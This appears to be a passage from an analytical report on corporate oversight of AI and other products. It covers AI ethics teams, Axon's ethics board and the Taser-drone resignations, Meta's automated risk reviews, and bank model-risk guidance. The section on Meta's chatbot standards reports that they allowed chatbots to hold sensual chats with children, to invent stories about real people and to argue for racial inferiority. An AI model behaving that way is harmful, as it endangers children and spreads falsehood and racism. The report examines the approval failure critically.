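Ethics staff also cut back their requests before making them, because they could guess which ones the product team would refuse. A company that counted only rejected recommendations would therefore underestimate how much its ethics staff had given up. A high acceptance rate could mean that product teams were responsive, or that staff had stopped making requests they expected to be refused.

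### Turnover and personal risk

Ethics teams bring in no revenue, so they are vulnerable to cuts when money is short. Employers laid off several participants in the Ahlawat study, some before the research began and others after their interviews. One company dismissed a senior ethics employee and informally asked a volunteer to carry on some of the work. Such a dismissal also destroys the relationships the person relied on to get things done.

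Ali and colleagues call a related problem the "individualization of risk". If no procedure requires anyone to object to a product, objecting becomes a personal act, and whoever does it may annoy the colleagues and managers their career depends on. One man, who had started his company's AI ethics work and later left, expected that he would have to be the whistleblower if a serious fault came up around a launch, and he saw nothing to protect him. He also thought it unfair that staff too junior to cancel a product had to tell teams that they should cancel it.

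The researchers found that this weighed most on people from marginalised backgrounds. One woman of colour said that the work "hits differently" for people who have experienced discrimination, and that she often felt she had to speak up. Many participants mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 was widely reported. The studies don't measure how often objectors lose their jobs or miss promotion. But the fear alone can keep people quiet, and it led some of those who did take part in the research to refuse to be recorded.

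More recent work suggests that conditions have improved only a little. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of them reported that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI work. The newest studies describe more dedicated jobs, but also insecure posts, burnout and teams much smaller than those building the models. Startups tend to do worse than large companies. The review probably includes at least one of the two interview studies, so it isn't wholly independent confirmation. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so it is hard to dismiss as the view of hostile outsiders.

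### Decoupling

Ali and colleagues explain their findings using the concept of decoupling, from the sociology of organisations. Decoupling means that an organisation's practice differs from its stated policy. For example, a school principal may announce a teaching reform but seldom visit classrooms to see whether anyone teaches differently. The organisation gets credit for the policy while its daily work goes on as before.

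A company's ethics commitments can fail at two points. The company may publish a fairness principle but have nobody test its refund model, so the policy is not put into practice. Or somebody may test the model and find a fault, but the company launches it unchanged, so the testing does not achieve its purpose.

Ali and colleagues found gaps between policy and practice. They wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. A director elsewhere said he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that ethical problems rarely came up, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the business for racially biased algorithms. Ahlawat and colleagues mostly found a different kind of gap. One ethics team got a fairness measure built into the platform its company used to test new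 versions of products. Product teams could then see the result, but nothing obliged them to act on it.

The interviews describe ethics staff changing things more often than would be expected if companies set up ethics teams only for show, a charge known as "ethics washing". The scientist who was told that the findings would make no difference also described to Ahlawat and colleagues the release of a generative AI product, for which the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team refused because the feature would help sell the product, but it accepted more cautious settings elsewhere in the system. At another company, an engineer developed a way of distinguishing types of sensitive content for a period of high risk, and it grew into a broader project. Where companies had a fixed release procedure, named reviewers had to approve each stage, and they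 could insist on essential changes before launch while leaving slower ones for later.

In the first case, the product team gave way on everything except the feature it cared about most. In the second, a crisis gave the engineer temporary authority. In the third, the company had given its reviewers some formal power, so the case is evidence of what authority can do, not persuasion. These cases suggest that ethics staff can persuade a product team to make changes it doesn't much mind, but need help from the law, a crisis or senior management to win changes it resists. "Decoupled" is therefore too strong a word if it suggests that ethics staff have no effect. Ali and colleagues themselves stress how inconsistent the results were, which seems more accurate.

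Since 2023 the gap between policy and practice seems to have narrowed. Deng and colleagues found that earlier studies described fairness tests and documentation as improvised, often by one enthusiast, while later ones describe set procedures, internal audits and steering committees. Some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets, which partly answers the complaint about metrics. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers working with generative AI, likewise links published principles to staff training, and formal policies to adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system misbehave. These are correlations, so the principles may not have caused the practices, but they are evidence against the idea that policies are usually empty.

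They reveal little about the second gap, because a company can train its staff, test its model and still release it with the fault. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often a company approves an update even though a bias measure has crossed its threshold. The count would show the company whether its tests affected its decisions.

### Legal or compliance

If legal risk is the best argument ethics staff have, it might make sense to put them in the legal department. *Business Data Ethics* (Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues, 2024) covers this question, drawing on 23 interviews with senior managers and their advisers between September 2017 and March 2019. The interviews predate the two studies above and reflect senior management's perspective. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether policies reached the engineers. A gift from Facebook paid for part of the work.

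Most of the companies had given responsibility for ethics to the privacy office, largely by default, because employees already took awkward questions about data there. Others chose legal or compliance. The interviewees gave two reasons for preferring legal. Lawyers already checked how data was used throughout the company, so they were well placed to notice problems. They were also used to judging risks when the answer is uncertain, while compliance staff were more used to clear rules. A manager whose role had moved from compliance to the law department welcomed the change because it got people away from ticking boxes.

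The case for compliance, which has to be pieced together, is that clear rules are easier to apply across hundreds of projects and harder for a product team to dispute than a lawyer's judgement. Rules suit faults on which the law or company policy is already settled, so they are less suited to the refund model if nobody has decided how large a difference in refusals is acceptable.

I expect the legal department to be the stronger base overall, but its lawyers represent the company, a drawback the interviewees don't dwell on. If the refund model's fault is lawful and unlikely to reach the newspapers, the department has little reason to fight over it. Moving the reviewer there may give her objections more force but also limit what she objects to, much as happened to the team that switched from explainability to compliance.

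### The case for embedded advisers

A serious argument against giving an ethics reviewer a veto is that engineers who know the reviewer can hold up their launch have a reason to share as little as possible, as late as possible. A colleague who works alongside them and can't stop the launch may hear about a doubtful feature early in its design.

A former privacy officer interviewed by Hirsch and colleagues described something similar. When her job was compliance, the business units just tried to get things past her. After she began to talk about customers' trust instead, they discussed product design with her, and she thought the results were far better. She had changed her title and her approach, but the interview doesn't show that she had given up any power, so it only partly supports the argument.

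The same researchers describe companies that placed a junior privacy or ethics specialist in each business unit, near the engineers. The specialists settled simple questions and passed hard ones to a central team. A manager at one such company said this got "eyes on these things very early". Central teams that toured the business units had more trouble keeping up. One had 12 people for 2,000 deployments, and its leader, who had flown 250,000 miles that year, worried about what the team was missing.

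Other studies support involving ethics advisers early, but do not show that the advisers need to lack formal power. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff who worked inside product or engineering groups knew more about upcoming plans and could set their priorities better. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) found that when companies were deciding which AI ideas to pursue, adding ethical questions to the commercial criteria led to fuller discussion and could expose a serious flaw before they had spent much on the idea. But some of the central governance teams in that study decide which ideas go ahead, so they have both early knowledge and authority.

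A required review can also make product teams think about possible harms earlier. Ahlawat and colleagues found this at the companies with fixed release procedures, where teams expected the review. Sanna Ali, who led the 2023 study, reaches the opposite conclusion to the embedded adviser. In Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), she says that product teams can ignore an ethics worker who approaches them as an equal. She wants formal reviews at the start of development and the authority to require fixes, though she concedes that teams may complete the easy parts of a review and avoid the hard questions.

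Her worry about formal reviews has some support. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes how researchers joined a technology organisation to improve its templates, checklists and audits. They sat in on meetings, talked to developers and held five longer interviews, and concluded that the more pressing problem was resistance from practitioners, who felt the process had little to do with them. The study was small and covered only one organisation. A veto wouldn't obviously have cured the resistance, and might have made it worse.

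None of these studies compares embedded advisers with reviewers who can block a launch, so the claim that teams share less with reviewers who hold a veto remains plausible but untested. A company may also be able to have both. In most of the companies that Hirsch and colleagues studied, specialists in the business units passed difficult cases to a committee from several departments. Some of those committees could only make recommendations, but others could cancel a project. If the committee had that power, an adviser on the refund team could raise the skewed training data informally in the first month. She could then go to the committee if the product manager dismissed her concern, though she might still keep quiet if the product manager writes her appraisal.

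## Axon: an outside ethics board whose advice was overruled

Members of an outside ethics board have careers elsewhere, so they risk less by objecting than employees do. Axon, the Arizona company that makes the Taser stun gun and is the largest American producer of police body cameras, set up such a board in 2018 to advise it on AI policing products. Axon followed the board's advice on face recognition in 2019 but went against its advice on armed drones in 2022, and nine of the twelve members then resigned.

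### What Axon promised the board

The board first met on April 26, 2018. A year later it had eleven members, including computer scientists, lawyers, privacy specialists, people from law enforcement and a community organiser. Axon chose the first members, who then suggested and ratified others. The board's task was to guide the company, "not to formally approve particular products", according to its *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Axon offered each member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two annual meetings. Some members declined the money or gave it to charity.

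The board had no veto, but Axon promised in writing to let it discuss any new AI application that might carry substantial ethical risks and to consult it before launching a product that raised ethical concerns. The company also promised to explain how its algorithms worked and what data it had trained them on. Employees with concerns could go to an Axon manager outside the AI team's chain of command or to a designated board member. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school run by board member Barry Friedman, drafted the board's agendas and helped write its reports.

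Jeremy Gillula, another member, said in MuckRock's *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data* that, as far as he knew, the board could not force anyone at Axon to do anything, and its power was "the ability to speak". But members signed non-disclosure agreements that covered products still in development, so they could discuss a product freely only after Axon had made it public. The agreements were one reason some civil rights advocates refused to join.

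### Face recognition in 2019

About forty civil rights groups wrote to the board on the day it first met, urging it to declare real-time face recognition on body cameras unethical in all circumstances. The board spent a year on the question and considered three possible uses: identifying a driver who had forgotten her licence, finding missing people, and spotting people on a local "most wanted" list. In June 2019 it concluded that the technology was too unreliable for body cameras and made more errors with women, young people and people of colour. It left open whether such use could ever be justified if the technology improved.

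The board asked Axon to commit to not developing face-matching products, either for its cameras or for the online system where police store their footage. Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, accepted the advice but made a narrower commitment. According to Complex, he said that Axon would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time". That wording left Axon free to continue its research and to reverse the decision later.

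The promise was also easy to make, because Smith had said the previous August that face recognition was not accurate enough for law enforcement, and Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product. The board may have done little more than get the company to commit publicly to a view it already held, though this made the view harder to drop quietly.

Axon's withdrawal of a new tool for collecting data from social media is better evidence of the board's influence. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the nine members credit the board with that decision. This is their own account, but they also admit that Axon had rejected their advice on other occasions.

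### The vote on armed drones

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. A Taser fires barbed probes that deliver an electric shock, but its range is only about 25 feet, so officers facing an armed person often use a gun instead. A drone could bring the Taser close while the officer stayed back. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes how the board spent more than a year on the proposal and considered only this use, which it found the most persuasive.

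The board first designed the safest pilot it could. A lock would prevent the drone from firing until a supervisor confirmed that the shot complied with the rules. Police would need approval from a legislature, and Axon could disable the drones of any customer that misused them. In May 2022 the members voted eight to four against going ahead even on those terms.

The minority argued that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year, and that a trial in a few cities was worth the risk if it might reduce that number. The majority took the benefit seriously but did not trust the safeguards to hold outside a pilot. The United States has some 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality. Many don't enforce their own policies, and officers dismissed by one agency often find work at another.

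On May 24 a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon (2022) announced on June 2 that it had "formally begun" developing a Taser drone to stop mass shootings, with a proof of concept due in 2023 and a full system in 2024. Axon planned to station drones in schools and other public places, where a remote operator could use them against a gunman within a minute. It acknowledged in the same release that most of the board had voted against police use of such drones, and said it had asked the board to "re-engage" in light of the shootings.

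Smith argued that the only workable response to a mass shooter was another person with a gun, and that society needed something better. He compared the drones to sprinklers, noting that fires killed 3,500 Americans in 2020 while firearm injuries killed 45,222. (The second figure covers all gun deaths, of which mass shootings are a small part.) He told the Associated Press that he had gone public partly because he was "catastrophically disappointed" in the police at Uvalde, who waited more than an hour to confront the gunman (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). He also said he wanted to start a public conversation. The idea predates Uvalde, since Smith had described such a system in a 2019 book, but the shooting helps explain the timing of his announcement.

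Friedman replied that a product at least a year or two away did not justify bypassing the board. In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), he says he had "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the members. Axon told them shortly before the announcement and went ahead despite their objections. They had never evaluated armed drones in schools and had not yet had a chance to explain their vote on the narrower plan.

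Axon was entitled to reject the advice, and the members who resigned said they had always understood that. They complained that it had also broken its promise to consult them. Mecole Jordan-McBride's resignation supports this, because she had voted for the pilot, as she confirms in The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school*, but still resigned with the others. She considered the school plan an emotional response that nobody had thought through. The promise, as the board published it in 2019, covered even applications that the company was still considering, so the members seem to have the stronger argument, though Axon could answer that announcing a project is different from launching a product.

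### Why Axon paused

Axon announced the project knowing how the board had voted, so the advice alone did not stop it. Public criticism began at once. DroneDJ's *Axon begins Taser drone development amid backlash from ethics advisory board* (2022) described contempt on social media by June 3. The board itself publicly called the plan dangerous, but Smith continued to defend it.

Then Wael Abd-Almageed, a board member, told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were resigning. Smith announced a pause soon afterwards, on June 5, "in light of feedback", according to *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022), a Reuters story published by Al Arabiya. The nine published their joint statement the next day.

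Friedman and colleagues attribute the pause to the resignations, but they are not neutral, since they were the ones who resigned. EFF (2022), a digital rights group whose litigation director was one of the nine, thanked both the board members and everyone who had complained online. Smith did not name a single cause. He called it "unfortunate" that members had left before Axon could address their questions. The sequence suggests that the resignations decided the timing, because three days of criticism had not led Smith to pause and the news of a mass departure apparently did. The resignations might have received much less attention without the wider outcry.

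The pause also cost Axon no revenue, because it had no Taser drones on sale. Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) quotes a statement in which Smith now called the school drone "an idea, not a product" and said the delivery date had only been an indication of what might be possible. The episode therefore can't show whether resignations would stop a product that already makes money.

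The members could explain why they resigned partly because Axon had already spoken publicly about the school drone, and their non-disclosure agreements did not cover what the company had made public. If Axon had developed the drone in secret, they could still have resigned, but they would have had to be much vaguer about their reasons.

### The council that replaced the board

The board disbanded shortly after the resignations. In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. Axon calls the council independent, but The Markup found a year later that one of the company's executive vice presidents led it. At the time, Axon's website did not have the council's operating principles or reports, and it no longer had the old board's reports. Axon has since published a year-end report on the council's work in 2023.

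The council has less access to Axon's work than the board was entitled to. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* limits the council's reviews to a small number of early-stage products each year. The old board didn't have time to examine everything either, but it chose its own priorities, and Axon had promised to bring it anything with serious ethical risks. The council is also advisory, with a role of offering insights and recommendations. The Jubitz Family Foundation, which filed a shareholder proposal to end the drone project, complained that Smith would not commit to following the council's advice.

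### What Axon has done since

Smith returned to the subject about seven months later, when he announced partnerships with several drone makers and demonstrated new drone technology at a company conference in January 2023. In July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian manufacturer of drones and ground robots. That September a spokesman told The Markup that the company was still exploring a Taser drone in its research programme but had nothing to sell. Axon did not directly say whether the new council was advising on it.

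Axon was slower to return to face recognition. On December 3, 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could recognise faces. Up to 50 officers took part, and the force was the first in the world to try Axon's version, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). The software looked for about 7,000 people on a "high risk" watch list, as reported in Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada* (2025). The old board had discussed a similar "most wanted" use in 2019 but neither approved nor rejected it.

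Axon (2025) said it was starting outside the United States, in places where police use of the technology was already growing, and that it was proceeding "with insights from" the council. This wording does not show whether the council approved the trial or whether any member opposed it. According to UNB, the company also declined to name the outside supplier of the face recognition model, so it is harder for others to check the error rates that had worried the old board.

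The police planned to finish the test by the end of December, but Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026) still described it as under way in April. Kate Robertson, a researcher at Citizen Lab, thought it was probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada.

The trial does not strictly break the 2019 promise, which applied only to commercial products and only "at this time". Face recognition may also have improved enough in six years to justify reconsidering it. The old board had expected to do so itself once the technology was far more accurate and worked equally well for different groups, but the board no longer existed by 2025.

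### Resignation as a sanction

Because of the resignations, Smith had to retreat in public within days of a major announcement, and Axon later had to defend itself against a shareholder proposal. But the resignations did no obvious damage to Axon's business. Axon (2025) reported that revenue grew by 33% in 2024 to $2.1 billion. This was the third year in a row of growth above 30%, starting with the year of the resignations.

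Axon had invited the board to look at the school plan, and members who stayed could have pressed for the safeguards they had already designed. But a board that stays after the company has bypassed it also lends its reputation to whatever the company does next. Friedman told The Record that outsiders had often attacked members for working with Axon at all. After the board collapsed, people in civil liberties and racial justice groups wrote to say that it had been right both to do the work and to stop.

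Members of an advisory board can put pressure on a company by threatening to resign, but they lose that leverage once they leave. The nine who resigned gave up their access to Axon's plans and its promise to consult them, and the company was then free to write weaker terms for their successors. They could still publish what they had learned, as they did in January 2023, but they could learn nothing more from inside the company. When Axon returned to face recognition, a former chair of the board voiced his concern to a reporter, and Axon had no more obligation to answer him than any other critic.

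## Meta: product risk review and the approval of chatbot rules

Axon could announce a product over its ethics board's objections because the board had no place in the company's release process. At Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, product teams had for years needed reviewers' consent before releasing a change. In 2025 Meta started to automate most of these reviews. That August, Reuters reported that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved a rulebook that let its chatbots hold romantic conversations with children.

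### How Meta reviewed products before 2025

Meta called the checks privacy and integrity reviews. Privacy reviewers looked at how a product would use people's data, and integrity reviewers looked at problems such as violent content and the spread of falsehoods. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, a report for the American public radio network NPR, Allyn and Bond (2025) write that people did almost all of this work. No update could go out to billions of users until the risk assessors had approved it.

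Meta's *Privacy progress update* describes the privacy half of the process as it stood around the start of 2024. A team of experts from several departments assessed each project and decided what had to change before launch. A later technical check confirmed that the engineers had built what the review required. Meta reviewed about 1,200 products, features and data practices a month. If the product team disputed a risk or a proposed fix, the dispute went to product and policy leaders and ultimately to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive.

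The reviewers could therefore delay a launch, and they had a veto that someone more senior could override. They probably used the veto mostly to bargain. Meta's job advertisement for a *Privacy Program Manager, AI Product* asked for someone to steer reviews of AI products towards "consensus-based" solutions.

The company has given one example of a delay. According to Facebook's *Sharing Progress on Our Privacy Work* (2020), the review of a pandemic grant scheme for small European businesses limited how the company could use applicants' data and delayed the launch until the safeguards were ready. A grant scheme is easy to delay because it earns nothing. Neither of these accounts shows how many launches reviewers refused or how often Zuckerberg overruled them.

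### What the 2019 order required

Part of this process had a legal basis. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken an earlier privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) also requires a privacy review before the company introduces any new or modified product, service or practice. The company must record the outcome, such as approval, conditional approval or rejection.

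Products that carry a material risk, including anything aimed at minors, need a longer written statement. It must list known safeguards that the company did not adopt, with a reason for each. The chief executive and an outside assessor receive these statements every quarter.

But the order doesn't give reviewers a veto. It requires the company to document "the decision or recommendation" that results from a review, so a reviewer who can only recommend would seem to satisfy it. It also doesn't require the reviewer to be a person, and it requires the company to adjust its programme as more efficient technology becomes available. Meta itself seems to have chosen to comply by waiting for human consent. The integrity reviews had even less legal support, because the order covers the handling of personal information and not the spread of harmful content.

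The order is stronger on independence. Meta can remove its chief privacy officer for product, Michel Protti, only if a majority of a committee of independent directors agrees. Zuckerberg doesn't control that committee, according to an FTC fact sheet. He must also personally certify that the company is complying, which exposes him to civil and criminal penalties. Two FTC commissioners voted against the settlement. The law firm ZwillGen reported that they worried the committee would mainly handle paperwork and be relatively powerless.

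In its first report, in 2021, the outside assessor found that the foundations of the privacy programme were in place but that the programme needed substantial further work. In 2023 the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* proposed to bar Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that no material gaps remained. That would have given the assessor a temporary veto over every launch. The FTC blacked out the findings about privacy review in the public version, so readers can't tell whether reviewers had missed risks, been overruled or merely kept poor records.

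### Automating the reviews

In March 2025 Protti told staff that Meta was "empowering product teams". Internal documents that Allyn and Bond obtained show that he was referring to a plan to automate up to 90% of the company's risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements it had to meet. The team would then verify for itself that it had met them before launching.

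People would still review some projects, such as those that raised new risks or on which the product team wanted more feedback. But human review would no longer be the default, and the product team would decide whether to ask for it. At 1,200 reviews a month, automating 90% would leave about 120 for people. That could be sensible if those 120 were the projects that most needed human review, but this would depend heavily on whoever sorted them, and product teams have an obvious reason to describe their own projects as routine.

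Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. He said earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. He accepted that automation could streamline reviews but thought quality would suffer if Meta pushed it too far. A former executive expected more launches with "less rigorous scrutiny and opposition", and therefore more harm before anyone noticed a fault. A current employee close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible". Both spoke anonymously, and neither named a product that had gone wrong under the new system, which was only a few weeks old.

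Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that it still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues" and that it audited the automated decisions. The documents cast some doubt on the first claim, since they show the company considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people and integrity. They also suggest that users in the European Union might be partly shielded from the change, because Meta's Irish headquarters would still control product and data decisions there.

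Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, told the IAPP that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta" and accused NPR of mischaracterising the plan. But he confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision. He argued that people write the rules in advance, for instance on when a product must delete data, and software applies them. Anything the rules flag or don't cover goes to a person.

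Humans would still decide what is acceptable in general, as Sherman says, but if NPR's documents are accurate, in most cases no reviewer would decide whether a particular product was ready. Sherman's example ended with "a final human review", which is hard to reconcile with an instant decision followed by the product team's own verification. In his account the system flags problems for a human to review, while in NPR's the product team decides whether to involve one. Both routes may exist, but they offer different protection.

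There is a reasonable case for the new system. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years in public policy at Facebook, told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, though she also wanted people to check it. A product team may also find it harder to argue against a fixed requirement than against one reviewer's objection, since ethics staff elsewhere depend heavily on persuasion. The system works best for risks the company already understands, because a questionnaire is less likely to catch a harm that nobody thought to ask about.

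### The cuts, and the position in late 2026

In October 2025 Meta dismissed more than 100 people from its risk organisation, according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025). Most of them had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. Protti explained in a memo that the company had moved from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent automated process. AI would now review low-risk updates, and people would audit the results later. People would still review high or novel risks themselves. Shibu's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (2025) reports that Meta also cut 600 jobs in its AI division that week.

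The FTC order protected Protti's job but not the jobs of the reviewers under him. His independence didn't preserve their authority, since Protti himself handed decisions to product teams and announced the cuts. He may have been convinced that the new system was better.

By March 2026 Meta had made privacy review part of a wider programme called Risk Review. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) writes that AI does a first pass in most cases, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact problems. He wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". He says "the results are clear", but doesn't give an error rate or a count of the risks the system caught or missed.

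According to a 2026 version of Meta's *Privacy progress update*, the company reviews 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, 50% more than before. The system applies hundreds of reusable requirements. When none fits, as with some AI products, senior experts decide, and Meta turns their decision into a new requirement. Meta now counts privacy in engineers' performance evaluations, which partly addresses Krieger's complaint about incentives. The update's risk review section no longer mentions escalation to the chief executive, though that step may still exist.

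Meta has also had trouble with automation outside risk review. Its broader plan to replace staff with AI unravelled after employees rebelled and the technology disappointed, according to *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). In November 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported employees' complaints that AI moderators misjudged posts that had to be read in context. Meta replied that its latest systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting against posts that broke its rules. Judging posts is a different task from judging product launches, so these reports are weak evidence about risk review. Meta's reply does show, however, that the company can produce figures comparing AI and human error rates.

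### The chatbot standards

Meta staff and contractors used the company's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages, to judge which behaviour was acceptable when they built and trained its AI assistant and chatbots. A Reuters investigation, carried in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, found that the standards permitted romantic or sensual conversation with a child and comments on a child's attractiveness, though they forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed chatbots to write false stories about living people if the chatbot labelled them untrue, and to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

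Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters sent questions in August 2025, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt or engage in romantic roleplay with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said such conversations should never have been allowed. He conceded that Meta had enforced its ban on these conversations inconsistently. He also said the company had not revised other passages that Reuters had raised. Meta declined to share the updated document.

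According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards. Reuters identifies the other approvers only by department, and gives no names, dates or reasons for any of the approvals. It is therefore unclear whether they all approved the same version, whether any of them had asked for changes, or whether one refusal would have blocked the standards.

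The approvers may have read the passages on children and thought them acceptable, or they may have signed a very long document after reading only the parts that concerned their own department. Someone may have objected and been overruled, or added the passages after the others had approved. Stone's word "erroneous" suggests a drafting mistake, but a spokesman might well use that word in any of these cases. I find it hard to believe that it was only a drafting mistake, because the text included sample sentences and a cutoff at age 13, so at least one person, not necessarily an approver, had thought about where the limit should be.

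The document also included a caveat that its standards didn't necessarily describe ideal or even preferable answers. An approver might have thought they were setting the outer limit of what a chatbot could do, without endorsing everything inside it. That would explain some of the odder examples, but it is a poor defence of the passages on children, because a reviewer setting that limit is supposed to refuse what should fall outside it.

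The document is good evidence that having an ethicist among the approvers did not keep out the passages on romantic chats with children. It would be unfair to conclude from it that the chief ethicist personally approved of such chats.

### Inquiries and litigation

Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the day after Reuters published its report. Senator Markey, who had written to Zuckerberg about AI chatbots in 2023, wrote again to complain that Meta had not revised the rules until Reuters made them public. Meta had in fact deleted the passages on children shortly before publication, but only because Reuters had asked about them. In September 2025 the FTC ordered Meta and six other companies to provide information about their companion chatbots.

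In October, Meta announced parental controls that would leave some decisions about blocking its AI characters to parents. Parents would be able to switch off their children's chats with AI characters or block particular ones, and see some information about what the children discussed but not the full conversations (Fortune, 2025).

A much larger case ended in August 2026, when Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion, less than ten days into a trial in California. Meta admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The lawsuit alleged that features of Instagram and Facebook drove compulsive use (California Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*). The settlement is therefore not a verdict on the chatbot standards. It also leaves open some state investigations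 into Meta's products, which Colorado's attorney general listed in a letter. PPC Land notes that the letter is not attached to the judgment, so the public can't tell whether those investigations cover chatbots.

According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), the settlement creates a new kind of overseer, an independent auditor who will have access to Meta's data, systems, records and staff and will report to a committee of attorneys general. The auditor will check whether Meta keeps to agreed limits, such as two hours of use a day for most teenagers. Courts can enforce the terms, and Meta's management can't overrule the courts. Nothing in those terms suggests that the auditor would approve new products or chatbot rules.

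### Losing the power to block, and failing to use it

Critics of Meta's automated reviews fear that products will launch without being seen by a reviewer who would have objected. In the case of the chatbot standards, Meta's lawyers, policy staff and ethicist were asked and gave their approval. Restoring reviewers' power over launches would address the critics' fear, but it wouldn't help when the people asked to approve something don't object.

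Approvers are more likely to refuse if they have to explain their decisions. The FTC order already requires a list of each safeguard that Meta rejected, with the reason. If the chatbot standards had required a similar record, somebody would have had to write down why Meta preferred the passages on children to a flat ban. That person might have noticed the problem, and if not, investigators would at least know whose reasoning to examine. But the order covers only personal information, so it applies to how a chatbot stores a child's messages and not to whether the chatbot should flirt with the child.

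Reuters did not date the approvals, so they can't be blamed on the automation of risk review. But the chatbot standards resemble the new system in that senior staff approve general rules, which others then apply without asking them again. A mistake in a reusable requirement affects every product it covers until somebody notices, whereas under the old process each product got a fresh review even if a reviewer had wrongly approved the previous one. The passages in the chatbot standards were removed only after a reporter asked about them.

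## Banks: model reviewers who can restrict a model's use

From 2011 to 2026, American bank regulators asked banks to have reviewers with the power to restrict a model's use and a reason to exercise that power. Banks rely on models to decide who gets a loan, what a security is worth and how much capital to hold, and a bad model can lose a lot of money before anybody notices. In model risk management, people outside the development team test a model before the bank uses it and keep checking it afterwards.

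The founding text is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It is usually called SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve letter that came with it. The FDIC, which insures deposits, adopted it in 2017. The three agencies replaced it in April 2026 with a shorter, looser version, but the original sets out reviewers' powers much more fully.

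### Effective challenge

The 2011 text covers quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, whether they use traditional statistics or machine learning. A model can do damage if it contains an error, and even a sound model can do damage if somebody uses it for a job it wasn't built for. Reviewers therefore have to examine how the bank uses a model as well as its mathematics.

The regulators' guiding principle was "effective challenge", which they defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and bring about appropriate changes. By that definition, a reviewer who identifies a fault but can't get anyone to fix it has not provided effective challenge. Many of the ethics staff interviewed at technology companies were in that position.

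Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives if they work separately from the developers and if the bank pays and assesses them on the quality of their reviews. The Federal Reserve and OCC did not think a bank could rely on a model's users to challenge it, because users are less likely to dispute results that benefit them. A lending manager with a sales target will soon complain if a model refuses too many applicants, but may never mention that it approves too many.

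Competence means technical skill and a good knowledge of the business that uses the model. Influence comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior management. The FDIC's copy of the guidance (2024) adds that validators, who test the model, should have explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings. Whoever they report to should have enough standing to get faults fixed. A bank can show this influence by pointing to models it has changed after a review.

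The regulators were fairly flexible about where reviewers sat in the organisation. They described independence as a way to get the incentives right, "not an end in itself", and let developers do some of the testing if an independent person reviewed it critically.

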